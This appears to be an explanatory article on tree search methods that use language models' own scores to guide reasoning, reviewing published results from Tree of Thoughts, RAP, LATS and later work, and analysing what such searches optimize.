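Levin tree search also guarantees that if the tree contains a finished answer with cost $c$, the program will reach a finished answer after extending at most $c$ states. The program extends states in order of cost, so every state it extends before then has a depth of at most $c$ times its path probability. The path probabilities of separate branches add up to no more than 1, so the depths of those branches add up to no more than $c$. For example, a finished answer three thoughts deep with a path probability of 0.05 has a cost of 60. If the program samples three thoughts per state, as in the experiments,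 it will generate at most 180 thoughts before finishing.

The guarantee covers only the thoughts that the program sampled, so the search can still miss a good step that the model never wrote. It also guarantees only that the search will reach a finished answer, which may be wrong, and the program returns the first one it reaches. When the program computes costs with a low temperature, it behaves much like a depth-first search, since almost all the probability goes to the most likely path. At a high temperature, it works through the tree level by level.

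### Averaging over many attempts

Monte Carlo tree search revisits the same branches many times and averages their scores. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* calls its version RAP, for "reasoning via planning". Each iteration has four phases.

1. In selection, the program starts at the problem and moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level, until it reaches a state with no children.
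2. In expansion, the proposer writes several next thoughts from that state. In RAP, the model also predicts the situation that each would lead to.
3. In simulation, the program continues one branch to a finished answer, choosing the thought with the highest immediate self-score at each step.
4. In back-propagation, it uses the scores from that path to update the value of every state along the way.

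The program makes its choices during selection by a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). For a child with mean score $\bar{v}$ that the program has visited $n$ times, out of $N$ visits to the parent, the formula is

$$\text{UCT} = \bar{v} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

The first term favors branches that have scored well, and the second favors branches that the program has hardly tried. The designer chooses the weight $w$. With $w = 1$ and ten visits in all, three branches might compare as follows:

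| Branch | Mean self-score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 5 | 0.68 | 1.38 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Third | 0.6 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.48 |

The program tries the second branch, although its mean is the lowest, because two visits are not much evidence. If the new attempt scores 0.9, the mean rises to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.63. The branch's bonus falls to 0.89, but its total of 1.53 is still the highest, so the program tries it again. If the new attempt scores 0.1 instead, the mean falls to 0.37, and the program tries the third branch next. With $w = 0.1$, the program would have tried the first branch instead of the second.

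Unlike a beam search, this method never has to discard a branch permanently, because a neglected branch's bonus grows slowly as the program visits the others. One unlucky rating of "impossible" therefore does less damage. But averaging only helps with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A simulated game of Go ends in a win or a loss under the rules, while a simulated line of reasoning in RAP ends with more of the model's own scores. If the model consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake, more iterations will only bring the average closer to that inflated score.

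*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* also replaces plain averaging for math and logic problems, setting a step's value to the highest average score per step on any path the program has found through it. If one path through a step averages 0.8 and another averages 0.45, the step's value is 0.8. This makes sense when one good solution is enough, but a single overrated path can set the value.

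The design saves model calls in two ways. Measuring agreement requires sampling many answers, so the program leaves that score out during simulation and uses scores that need fewer calls. Unvisited branches have no average yet, so the program gives them a quick self-score to start with, whereas classical versions try each one first.

After the last iteration, the program has to choose an answer. It can follow the highest-valued step at each level, take the finished state it visited most often, or take the path from the best-scoring iteration, which often worked best. For math problems, where only the final number matters, it can also combine the answers from all its iterations.

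### Bringing in results from outside

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, built a Monte Carlo search called LATS for tasks in which the model can act, for example by searching Wikipedia or clicking through an online shop. A thought may include an action, and the result of the action becomes part of the state. The evaluator scores the state after seeing this result, so it can take into account that a search found nothing or that a program crashed. The value of a new state is

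$$V(s) = \lambda\, LM(s) + (1 - \lambda)\, SC(s)$$

where $LM$ is the model's rating and $SC$ measures how often the model proposed the same action when sampled several times.

When an attempt ends, an external check gives it a score, which the program passes back up the tree. If the attempt succeeded, the search stops. If it failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program adds this to later prompts for both the proposer and the evaluator. This changes the model's output probabilities without changing its weights.

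The external check varies by task. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the system gets feedback from the environment on whether its answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues gave the same feedback to the competing methods that acted in the environment, but someone with a real question wouldn't have it. In the shopping task, the score is the share of the customer's requirements that the purchased item meets.

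In the programming task, the score is the share of tests that a program passes, usually out of four. An interpreter runs the tests, but a language model writes them. If the model misunderstands the problem in the same way when writing the program and the tests, a wrong program can pass them all. The benchmark's own tests are used only to grade the program that the search returns.

LATS also has to be able to undo its actions. This is easy for text, since the program can paste in an earlier version, and it was possible in the shop because the shop was a simulation. A search that bought real things or sent real emails could not undo those actions.

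*Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) instead treats a verdict of "sure" or "impossible" as a noisy observation of a state's true usefulness, which the program can't see. A Monte Carlo planner then chooses whether to continue a branch, roll back a step or ask for a new thought. It can stop at any time with the best plan so far, so easy puzzles take less time than hard ones. The paper also tested the method on the Game of 24, but the scores weren't strictly self-scores, because GPT-3.5 wrote the thoughts and GPT-4 Turbo judged them. GPT-4 Turbo also decided whether a finished attempt had solved the puzzle, although a line of code could have checked that.

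### Who decides what

The table shows how the published systems divide the work. It includes external checks that could affect the search, but not those that researchers used only to grade answers afterwards.

| Search | What the model's judgement supplies | External check | What the code decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, Game of 24 (Yao and colleagues) | Whether the remaining numbers can make 24 | None | Weights of the verdicts, states kept, number of levels |
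| Depth-first, crosswords (Yao and colleagues) | Confidence in each word, and whether the other clues can still be filled | None | When to prune and stop, and which board to return |
| Beam search (Xie and colleagues) | Probability and correctness of each step | None, though Python works out the answers in math tasks | $\lambda$, number of chains, amount of randomness |
| Levin tree search (Pendurkar and Sharon) | Only the probability of the text | None | Cost formula, temperature, stopping at the first finished answer |
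| Monte Carlo, RAP | Probability, correctness or usefulness of steps, agreement, predicted results of moves | None, though the block-stacking search allows only legal moves | $w$, how values combine, which path to return |
| Monte Carlo, LATS (Zhou and colleagues) | Rating after feedback, agreement, accounts of failures | Correct answers, test results or shop scores, depending on the task | $\lambda$, $w$, number of attempts |

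Some decisions in the last column look like matters of judgement, such as whether one "sure" should outweigh three "maybes" or whether a full crossword is better than a partly filled one. A designer made these decisions in advance, and the model doesn't affect them unless someone puts the question in a prompt.

### Design changes in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work is about cost. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built a search for questions that require several web searches, with limits on both tokens and tool calls. The same model proposes actions and criticizes them. To choose which state to extend, the program draws at random with weights of

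$$V(s)^{1/r}$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains (whichever of the two is lower). Take two states with values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the program picks the better one two times in three. When only a quarter is left, the exponent is 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and it picks the better one 94% of the time. The search therefore explores early and concentrates on its best branch towards the end, without the exploration weight that UCT needs.

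The critic also rates only how much the latest action added, because models tend to be overconfident about the overall quality of their reasoning. The program adds this rating to the value of the previous state. If the action added nothing, the program prompts the model for a different approach. If it helped, the program searches deeper, and once the value passes a threshold, it prompts the model for an answer. Rating each action's contribution should make it easier to spot a search that turned up nothing new, but it may also inflate the value of long branches, because small overestimates at each step add up. As with Levin tree search, there is a proof that the method will probably reach an answer within a certain budget, but not that the answer will be right.

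Other systems replace self-evaluation with a separately trained evaluator. In their 2026 survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues describe many that use process reward models, which are networks trained to score individual reasoning steps. The program then has to combine the step scores into one. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), which compares several evaluators in a beam search, gives a partial solution the score of its worst step when it uses a process reward model. Two other evaluators in the comparison produce a single score at the end of the text so far. If three steps score 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, taking the worst gives 0.4, taking the last gives 0.9, and multiplying them, as Xie and colleagues did, gives about 0.32.

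A model can also write an evaluation function before the search begins. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristic functions for planning problems as Python code. Running this code to score each state takes little compute and gives the same result each time, and a person can read the function to see what raises a state's score. This works for problems with a formal description, such as stacking blocks, but it is hard to see how to write such a function for a short story.

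In the survey by Wei and colleagues, one group of methods searches over complete solutions instead of building answers step by step. Each state is a full answer, and each branch is a rewrite of it. The evaluator never has to predict how a partial solution will turn out, but its feedback is less precise because a score for a whole solution doesn't identify which step to fix.

The same survey describes systems that save the best reasoning a search finds and train the model on it. When they choose that reasoning using the model's own scores, the scores also affect later problems, because training changes the weights that produce the proposals and scores for the next search.

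## Does searching by self-scores give better answers?

In the first experiments, searching by self-scores raised GPT-4's success rate at the Game of 24 from 4% to 74%. Later studies found clear gains on some tasks and none on others. Much of the difference seems to come from how well the evaluator distinguished good branches from bad ones, although a search also needs a proposer that generates good branches.

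### The first results

Yao and colleagues used 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that orders them by how long people take. In May 2023, GPT-4 did as follows:

| Method | Puzzles solved | External check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | None |
| Chain of thought | 4% | None |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% | None |
| Up to ten rewrites of a direct answer | 27% | Feedback on whether each attempt was right |
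| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | Any right answer counts |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | Any right answer counts |
| Tree search, keeping one state | 45% | None |
| Tree search, keeping five states | 74% | None |

In the "best of 100" rows, a puzzle counted as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right. On most tasks that would overstate how useful the method is, because a user couldn't tell which attempt to trust. The comparison is fair here because a line of code can check every attempt. The search still solved 50% more puzzles, without using any such check.

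The search and the 100 chains used similar amounts of computation, with about 5,500 tokens generated per puzzle for the search and 6,700 for the chains. Yao and colleagues report a cost per puzzle of $0.74 for the search and $0.47 for the chains, but the token prices implied by their other figures would make the search cost about $0.37. Even if $0.74 is right, the same money would have bought only about 60% more chains, which probably would not have closed a gap of 25 points.

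Even when the search kept only one state, the success rate rose from 4% to 45%. Most of GPT-4's chains failed at the first step, and in the search the evaluator compared several first steps before one was chosen. With only one state, a single bad ranking makes the attempt fail. With five, the search can still succeed after some bad rankings, which is probably why the rate rose to 74%.

The crossword results come from 20 puzzles, so one puzzle makes up 5% of the last column:

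| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Tree search, returning the best board it visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Producing the last row requires the answer key. The two rows above it show that the search needed both of its ways of abandoning a bad branch. The evaluator's verdicts of "impossible" saved many wasted steps and helped overall. But without pruning, the search reached the correct board in four puzzles, though its output rule returned only one of them, and the search with pruning could not solve three of those four within its 100 steps. Pruning apparently also discarded some boards that led to the answer.

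On tasks that GPT-4 already did well, there was little left to gain. A simple search that voted on strategies and then on solutions scored 90% on 100 GSM8K problems, against 86% for a chain of thought. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend more on knowing facts, the scores were 83% and 82%. (The search also did better at creative writing, where no answer is correct.)

Yao and colleagues also ran the Game of 24 with the weaker GPT-3.5. The search solved 74% of the puzzles when GPT-4 both proposed and evaluated thoughts, and 19% when GPT-3.5 did both. It solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 evaluated, and 31% with the roles reversed. Using the weaker model as the evaluator therefore lowered the success rate by 10 points, while using it as the proposer lowered it by 43. Yao and colleagues concluded that proposing good thoughts was the bottleneck in this game, but most later work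 on tree search has argued the opposite.

### Results that depend on outside help

Some successes of tree search relied on external checks, so they are not evidence about self-scores. LATS used such checks, and its results show what a search can do with feedback. The searches by Yao and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues received no signal of whether they had succeeded.

A separately trained evaluator needs no external check during the search, but it usually learned from examples that someone had labelled as successes or failures. Agents that browse websites or look things up are an intermediate case, because each action returns facts from outside but the model alone judges whether those facts bring it closer to the goal.

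*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) compared tree search guided by the true reward for right answers with tree search guided by a trained critic's estimates, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 902 problems. Both searches started from the same texts and had the same budgets. As the budget rose from zero to its maximum, the average reward of the chosen answers increased by 0.119 with the true reward and by 0.025 with the critic. The true reward helped nearly five times as much, but it is seldom available outside experiments.

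### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how tree search depends on its judge. They had CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming, write database queries and Python programs for math problems. A judge then scored each program by the probability of answering "Yes" when asked if it was correct. They compared three ways of using the same judge:

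- Re-ranking samples several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction has the model rewrite its best program, for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one line or clause at a time. It finishes each partial program in several ways and gives the new step the highest score that any of these completions receives.

To control the judge's accuracy, the experiments first used simulated judges that had access to the correct result and reversed their scores at a fixed rate. When the judge was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to beat them.

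A likely reason is that re-ranking uses its scores once, while a search uses them at every step. Suppose a program keeps only one branch and chooses correctly 80% of the time. After three choices, it is still on a good branch about 51% of the time (0.8³), or 73% if its accuracy is 90%. A search that can return to other branches does better, but only if its scores eventually lead it to do so.

Scoring each step by its best completion may also have made the problem worse, as it can in RAP. Wei and colleagues recommend averaging over completions instead, because they consider a line of reasoning reliable only if a large share of its continuations are correct.

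With real judges, the results were as follows. Spider and Bird are collections of database questions. In each pair, the first figure is for re-ranking and the second for tree search, both as percentages of problems solved:

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one greedy answer) | 62.3 | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B on its own programs | 57.5 / 55.5 | 13.3 / 13.3 | 39.7 / 41.0 |
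| The same judge, using the results of running the programs | 65.5 / 62.5 | 21.0 / 22.7 | 42.8 / 46.0 |
| A perfect judge | 71.0 / 76.2 | 27.0 / 29.3 | 64.1 / 73.0 |

The second row is search by self-scores in the strict sense, and on both sets of database questions it did worse than taking the model's first answer. The scores were poor. When Chen and colleagues showed the model one right and one wrong program separately, the right one got the higher score 58% of the time on Spider, 49% on Bird and 62% on GSM8K. In 25 of 50 sampled Bird pairs that the model ranked wrongly, it had preferred a query that wouldn't run.

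Running the programs helped a great deal, raising the judge's accuracy to between 71% and 84%, still short of 90%. Tree search beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Spider with a perfect judge. The gaps on GSM8K are less certain than they look, because tree search was tested on 100 problems and re-ranking on 500. Tree search also took much longer. On Bird, with CodeLlama-13B judging its own programs, it took 296 seconds per question, compared with 17 for re-ranking.

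The 90% figure may not generalize, because it comes from one fairly weak proposer and one design. GPT-4 Turbo already ranked 94% of the GSM8K pairs correctly at the time, though only about 76% of the database pairs. Even with a perfect judge, a quarter of the Spider questions remained unsolved, so the limit was partly in the programs CodeLlama-13B could write.

### Correcting and verifying one's own work

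A related dispute concerns self-correction, where a model reviews and rewrites its answer. Like tree search, this requires the model to recognize a bad answer, but the program usually keeps no alternatives. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that without external feedback, models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. That finding makes the 27% for repeated rewriting in the Game of 24 less impressive, because the model received feedback each time on whether its last attempt had failed.

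Chen and colleagues report an extreme case in which iterative correction on GSM8K, with CodeLlama-13B judging its own answers, solved only 10.2% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for the model's first answers. When asked to fix a program, the model tended to copy it and add explanations in English. Python could not run the result, but the judge scored it higher, apparently because the explanations repeated words from the problem. Discarding programs that wouldn't run raised the share solved to 42.2%.

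*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the criticism of self-correction to self-verification in reasoning and planning tasks. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite view of self-correction.

Self-correction can overwrite a good answer with a bad one. Tree search offers some protection against this because it can keep both as branches and choose between them by score, but the protection depends on how accurate the scores are. Chen and colleagues saw the search commit to wrong partial programs that had high scores and explore little else.

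### Better results from web agents

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2025) offers the strongest reply to this pessimism. It tests GPT-4o on working copies of shopping, forum and classified-ad websites, with tasks such as finding the cheapest red Toyota below a certain price. The search program tries several actions from a page and extends the most promising one. To score a page, GPT-4o is given screenshots of the steps so far and rates the task as complete (1), on the way to success (0.5) or failing (0). The program averages 20 of these ratings. The search does not use the benchmark's own test of success, which grades only the final result.

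Search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on 910 tasks that involved images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on 812 other tasks. A Llama-3 agent improved even more on the first set, from 7.6% to 16.7%, but GPT-4o supplied the scores for its search, so the agent wasn't evaluating itself.

On a sample of 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues then varied the source of the scores:

| Score that guided the search | Tasks solved |
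|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| One GPT-4o judgement per state | 28.5% |
| Average of 5 judgements | 32.5% |
| Average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test of success | 43.5% |

The same model's judgements became much more useful when the program averaged them, which suggests that much of the error varied randomly from one judgement to the next. With 20 judgements, the search got about two-thirds of the improvement it got with the true test of success. That test isn't quite an upper limit, because it gives no credit for partial progress. Even with the true test, more than half the tasks remained unsolved, partly because the search could take no more than five actions and some tasks need ten or more.

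The results are closer at equal compute. Koh and colleagues had the agent attempt each task several times and used the same scores to choose the best attempt. The success rate levelled off at about 30% with seven attempts. A small search, extending up to five states at each step, used about as much compute as five attempts and solved 32% of tasks, a lead of two points or slightly more, or roughly four tasks out of 200. The largest search led by seven points but used several times the compute. Still, search kept improving with more compute after further attempts had stopped helping.

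Self-scores worked here, though they had failed for CodeLlama-13B, because GPT-4o is a stronger model and was given the page that each action led to instead of having to predict it. Execution results helped CodeLlama-13B in the same way. The websites were also copies, so the program could return to a branch by resetting the site and replaying the earlier actions.

The budget-limited search that Li and colleagues built in 2026, in which the critic rates only the latest action to avoid overconfidence, also did well. It beat parallel sampling (running independent attempts side by side) at every budget on four sets of questions, and its smallest budget was enough to beat parallel sampling with four times that budget. This is the best equal-compute result for self-scored search so far, and it held for both reasoning models and ordinary ones. But because the comparison tests the whole design at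 once, it can't show how much of the gain came from correcting overconfidence and how much from concentrating on the best branches as the budget ran out.

### Judging unfinished work

*Probe-and-Resume* (Xu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), however, found that the Monte Carlo tree search it tested did not significantly improve the success of agents that operate a computer by typing commands. At intermediate states, critics ranked the possible continuations only modestly better than chance.

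They found two causes. A critic that reads the record of commands sees only a small part of the computer, so it can miss a file that the agent damaged earlier. Halfway through a task, there is also often little evidence of whether the attempt will succeed. The second problem seems harder, because giving critics access to the computer hardly improved their judgements of intermediate states.

Xu and colleagues therefore changed when the program calls the critic. The program waits until the agent reports that it has finished, then gives the critic copies of the computer in its current and original states. The critic can run any command on these copies, including ones too destructive to try on the real computer. If it rejects the work, the agent resumes. The critic now checks finished work, so it no longer serves as a value function that forecasts how partial solutions will turn out.

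Early information about the outcome may not appear in the text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on an agent's hidden activations, the numbers its network computes internally. The classifiers could predict failure from the first round of interaction, when methods that read only the agent's visible behavior barely beat chance. A prompted evaluator also works from the visible record, so its score may leave out some of what the model represented while acting.

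Training the evaluator hasn't reliably solved the problem either. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a process reward model to guide a tree search in mathematics, and found no statistically significant gain over sampling complete solutions and picking the best. They tested one model on 23 problems, so a moderate gain could have gone undetected.

Even an accurate critic can lower an agent's success rate if the agent responds badly to being interrupted. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a separate critic to predict failure. It gave a failing attempt a worse score than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best, while two other agents lost at most a few points.

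The arithmetic behind this is simple. If $p$ is the share of attempts that would have failed anyway, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues and $d$ the share of good attempts that it spoils, the success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, with $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 points, because the agent had few successful attempts to spoil. With the same $r$ and $d$, an agent that failed 40% of the time would lose about 29 points. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even predicting failures perfectly would have gained only 4 to 8 points.

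This weakens the view that tree search needs only a better evaluator, though it applies less directly to a search that can return to the original branch. When interruptions do more harm than good, Vasudev and colleagues recommend letting attempts finish and then choosing among them.

### Search inside the chain of thought

An outside search now has to compete with reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing one of the first of these models, then dropped it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used a trained value model to guide a search for answers. They hoped to train on the results and repeat the process, much as AlphaGo's successors had improved by playing against themselves.

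Two obstacles stopped them. The number of possible continuations grows far faster for a text than for a chess position, and any weakness in the value model directly affected the quality of the text because that model guided every step. They also had trouble defining a single small step in general reasoning. They concluded that the method can still improve answers when a trained value model guides it, but that training a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remained a major challenge.

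DeepSeek instead trained the model by reinforcement learning on whole chains of reasoning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. Models trained this way often explore alternatives within a single chain. Asked to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a model might write 4 + 9 = 13, then write that 10, 13 and 13 don't lead to 24, and go back to try 13 − 9. Its chain contains something like a depth-first search, including the failed branch.

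The model itself keeps track of this tree and ranks its branches. Its evaluation is a sentence such as "that doesn't work", and its decision to go back is another sample from the conditional distribution. Unlike GPT-4's untuned evaluations in the Game of 24, these judgements come from training that favored chains that reached the right answer, which made useful doubting and backtracking more likely. The external check on answers was present only during training.

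Li and colleagues' results with reasoning models show that the two kinds of search can work together. But an outside program adds less when the model can recover from a bad first step by itself. Yao and colleagues had already advised using their method only where chain-of-thought prompting struggles, since it could require generating 5 to 100 times as many tokens.

Researchers have since used tree search in training too. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji et al. (2026) have an agent branch during training and reward only the final outcomes. When two attempts share their first steps, any difference in their outcomes comes from the steps after the branch. If one succeeds and the other fails, training can credit the later steps without using a model to score them. Across 11 sets of questions, this worked better than training on separate chains.

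### What tree search is used for in 2026

Many recent tree search systems for language models use scores that come from something other than the model's own evaluations. SPIRAL, a planning system by Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, stays fairly close to self-scoring by using three specialized language model agents inside a Monte Carlo search. *MedCoast* (2026) describes a search for medical questions in which a language model proposes the reasoning steps and a trained critic scores them. The critic rates each partial answer directly, so the program doesn't have to complete every branch.

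*Evaluator-in-the-Loop Monte Carlo Tree Search via LLM Agents for Motif Scaffolding* (2026) uses OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano as both critic and proposer in designing proteins around a fixed fragment. The model can only choose labels and permitted edits. Separate software predicts each design's structure and produces every measurement, so the model can't invent a score.

*HarnessFlow* (2026) applies the method to the code that surrounds an AI agent. Each state in the tree is a complete version of that code, scored by how well the agent performed with it on a set of validation tasks. The program favors the best versions when choosing which to refine, and it keeps the old ones with records of how they ran. A state's value is now measured on actual tasks, although a version can still do better on those tasks than on new ones.

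Research hypotheses can go through the same process when testing them takes few resources. Techzine's *Arbor enables AI agents to learn from their own mistakes* describes a system from Microsoft Research and Renmin University of China that treats each proposed change to software as a hypothesis. Agents test the hypotheses in separate environments, and a coordinator stores the results in a tree and decides what to try next. Failed experiments stay in the tree so the system doesn't repeat them.

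With equal budgets, Arbor raised accuracy on a search task from 45.3% to 67.7%, while the coding agents Claude Code and Codex reached 53.3% and 50%. This compares complete systems, so the tree may account for only part of the difference. The experiments also produced measurements that could contradict the model, which a vote among untested hypotheses would lack. The researchers still warned that a flawed metric mostly makes the system reach the wrong result faster.

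## What is the whole system maximizing?

A search program pushes a language model's output toward whatever scores well, whereas sampling a single answer involves no choice among alternatives. Wei and colleagues therefore describe tree search as optimization for one problem at a time. What such a system optimizes depends on both the score and how strictly the program follows it, which can differ between programs that use the same score.

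### Likely tokens and likely texts

Even a program that only maximizes probability can maximize the probability of each token or of the whole text. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to A as the first token and 0.4 to B. The most likely continuation of A has a probability of 0.35, and the most likely continuation of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. The most likely text starts with B and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

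*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two ways agree when a single text has more than half of all the probability. Each of that text's tokens must then have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding picks every one of them. The example doesn't meet this condition, because 0.36 is less than one half.

Beam search over tokens, ranked by likelihood, comes closer to finding the most probable text. If the program keeps the $k = 2$ most probable partial texts at each step, it keeps both A and B and finds the text with probability 0.36. It can still miss the most probable text if that text begins with several improbable tokens.

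### When the likeliest text is empty

It can be useful for a search to miss the highest-scoring output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds a translation model's most probable output. Adding a token cannot raise a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable output was an empty translation.

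Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Beam search with ten partial texts scored 30.3, although it missed the most likely translation 57.7% of the time. When the researchers fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0) on the sentences they could test.

Part of the explanation is that token probabilities multiply. A good translation of 25 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.4%. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of 1%, the empty translation is the most likely single output, even though 99% of samples would contain words.

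Better training might not remove the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a perfectly trained model whose training data contained a small share of bad examples, all drawn from the same ten texts. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one is still the most likely output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. A scientific abstract might have $2^{100}$ equally good versions, in which case one bad example in a trillion would be far more than enough to make a bad text the most likely output.

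They also found the most likely response of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, to each of 1,000 prompts. The response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. Most of LLaMA's non-empty responses were to factual questions with a single answer, while the instruction-trained versions tended to give empty responses to open-ended requests. Maximizing probability therefore works worst on tasks with many good answers, such as creative writing.

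Sampling rarely produces the most probable texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with repeated random draws. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it comes up only about once in five billion tries. Nearly every sequence that comes up has around 80 heads. Likewise, text sampled from a model usually has a typical probability rather than the highest possible one.

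Maximizing likelihood does help when each possible error is improbable but most samples contain at least one. Yoshida and colleagues describe 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Sampled stories average ten misspellings, and fewer than one in 30,000 has none, but the most likely story has no misspellings. A single mistake can also make a long chain of reasoning fail, so favoring more likely text somewhat might help there too.

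A search that fails to maximize its official score may be maximizing something else. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, worked backwards from the output of beam search to an objective that it maximizes exactly. For greedy decoding, which is beam search with $k = 1$, the objective is

$$\log p(y) - \lambda \sum_t \Big(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\Big)^2$$

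where $u_t$ is a token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, and $\lambda$ is very large. The second term penalizes every token that is less probable than the best one available at that point. In the example above, the text that starts with A has no penalty, and the text that starts with B has a penalty of $(\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.4)^2 \approx 0.16$ times $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.3, the text that starts with A wins. Meister and colleagues derive a similar penalty for wider beams and argue that it favors text with evenly spread surprisal, which people also seem to prefer.

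### Replacing likelihood with judgement

A self-scored search looks for a text $y$ with a high score $V(y)$ instead of a high probability $p(y)$. An evaluator would presumably rate an empty translation badly, which removes that particular failure (the next section covers the failures that strong maximizing of judgements brings). But the original probabilities still matter, because the proposer writes the candidates. The tilted distribution describes the mixture of the two influences:

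$$q_b(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{bV(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{bV(y')}}$$

The number $b$ sets how strongly the score counts. At $b = 0$, the distribution is the model's own. If one text scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 1.2 at $b = 2$ and about 2.7 at $b = 10$. As $b$ grows without limit, all the probability goes to the text with the highest score.

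This formula is the solution to an optimization problem. It gives the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V(y)] - \frac{1}{b}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$, in nats if the logarithms are natural. The tilted distribution therefore achieves the highest possible average score for a given divergence from $p$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that many methods for training models on human preferences aim for the same solution, with a reward in place of $V$.

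Suppose a model can write three plans for a story. It writes the first half the time and rates it 0.4, writes the second 30% of the time and rates it 0.6, and writes the third 20% of the time and rates it 0.9. Different ways of using the ratings give these probabilities:

| Rule | First plan | Second plan | Third plan | Nats from the model's own distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample one plan | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
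| Condition on one "good" verdict | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Tilt with $b = 2$ | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Sample five, keep the best-rated | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Tilt with $b = 10$ | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Always take the best-rated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

### Conditioning or maximizing?

The second row treats a rating as the probability that the evaluator calls a plan good. The program draws a plan, asks for one verdict, and starts again if the verdict is bad. The plans that survive have the distribution

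$$p(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(y)\,V(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,V(y')}$$

This is still a conditional distribution, with one more condition than before. The first plan has the lowest rating but remains the most probable because the model writes it so often. In the last row, by contrast, the original probabilities have no effect. The third plan would win even if the model wrote it once in a million tries, provided the program had enough samples to find it.

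*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) draws the same contrast for training. Maximizing reward alone collapses a model's distribution to what *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes as a small set of texts that obtain the highest reward. If the objective also penalizes KL divergence from the original model, its solution is a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under that reading, a search with a moderate $b$ looks for what the model would write given that the text is good.

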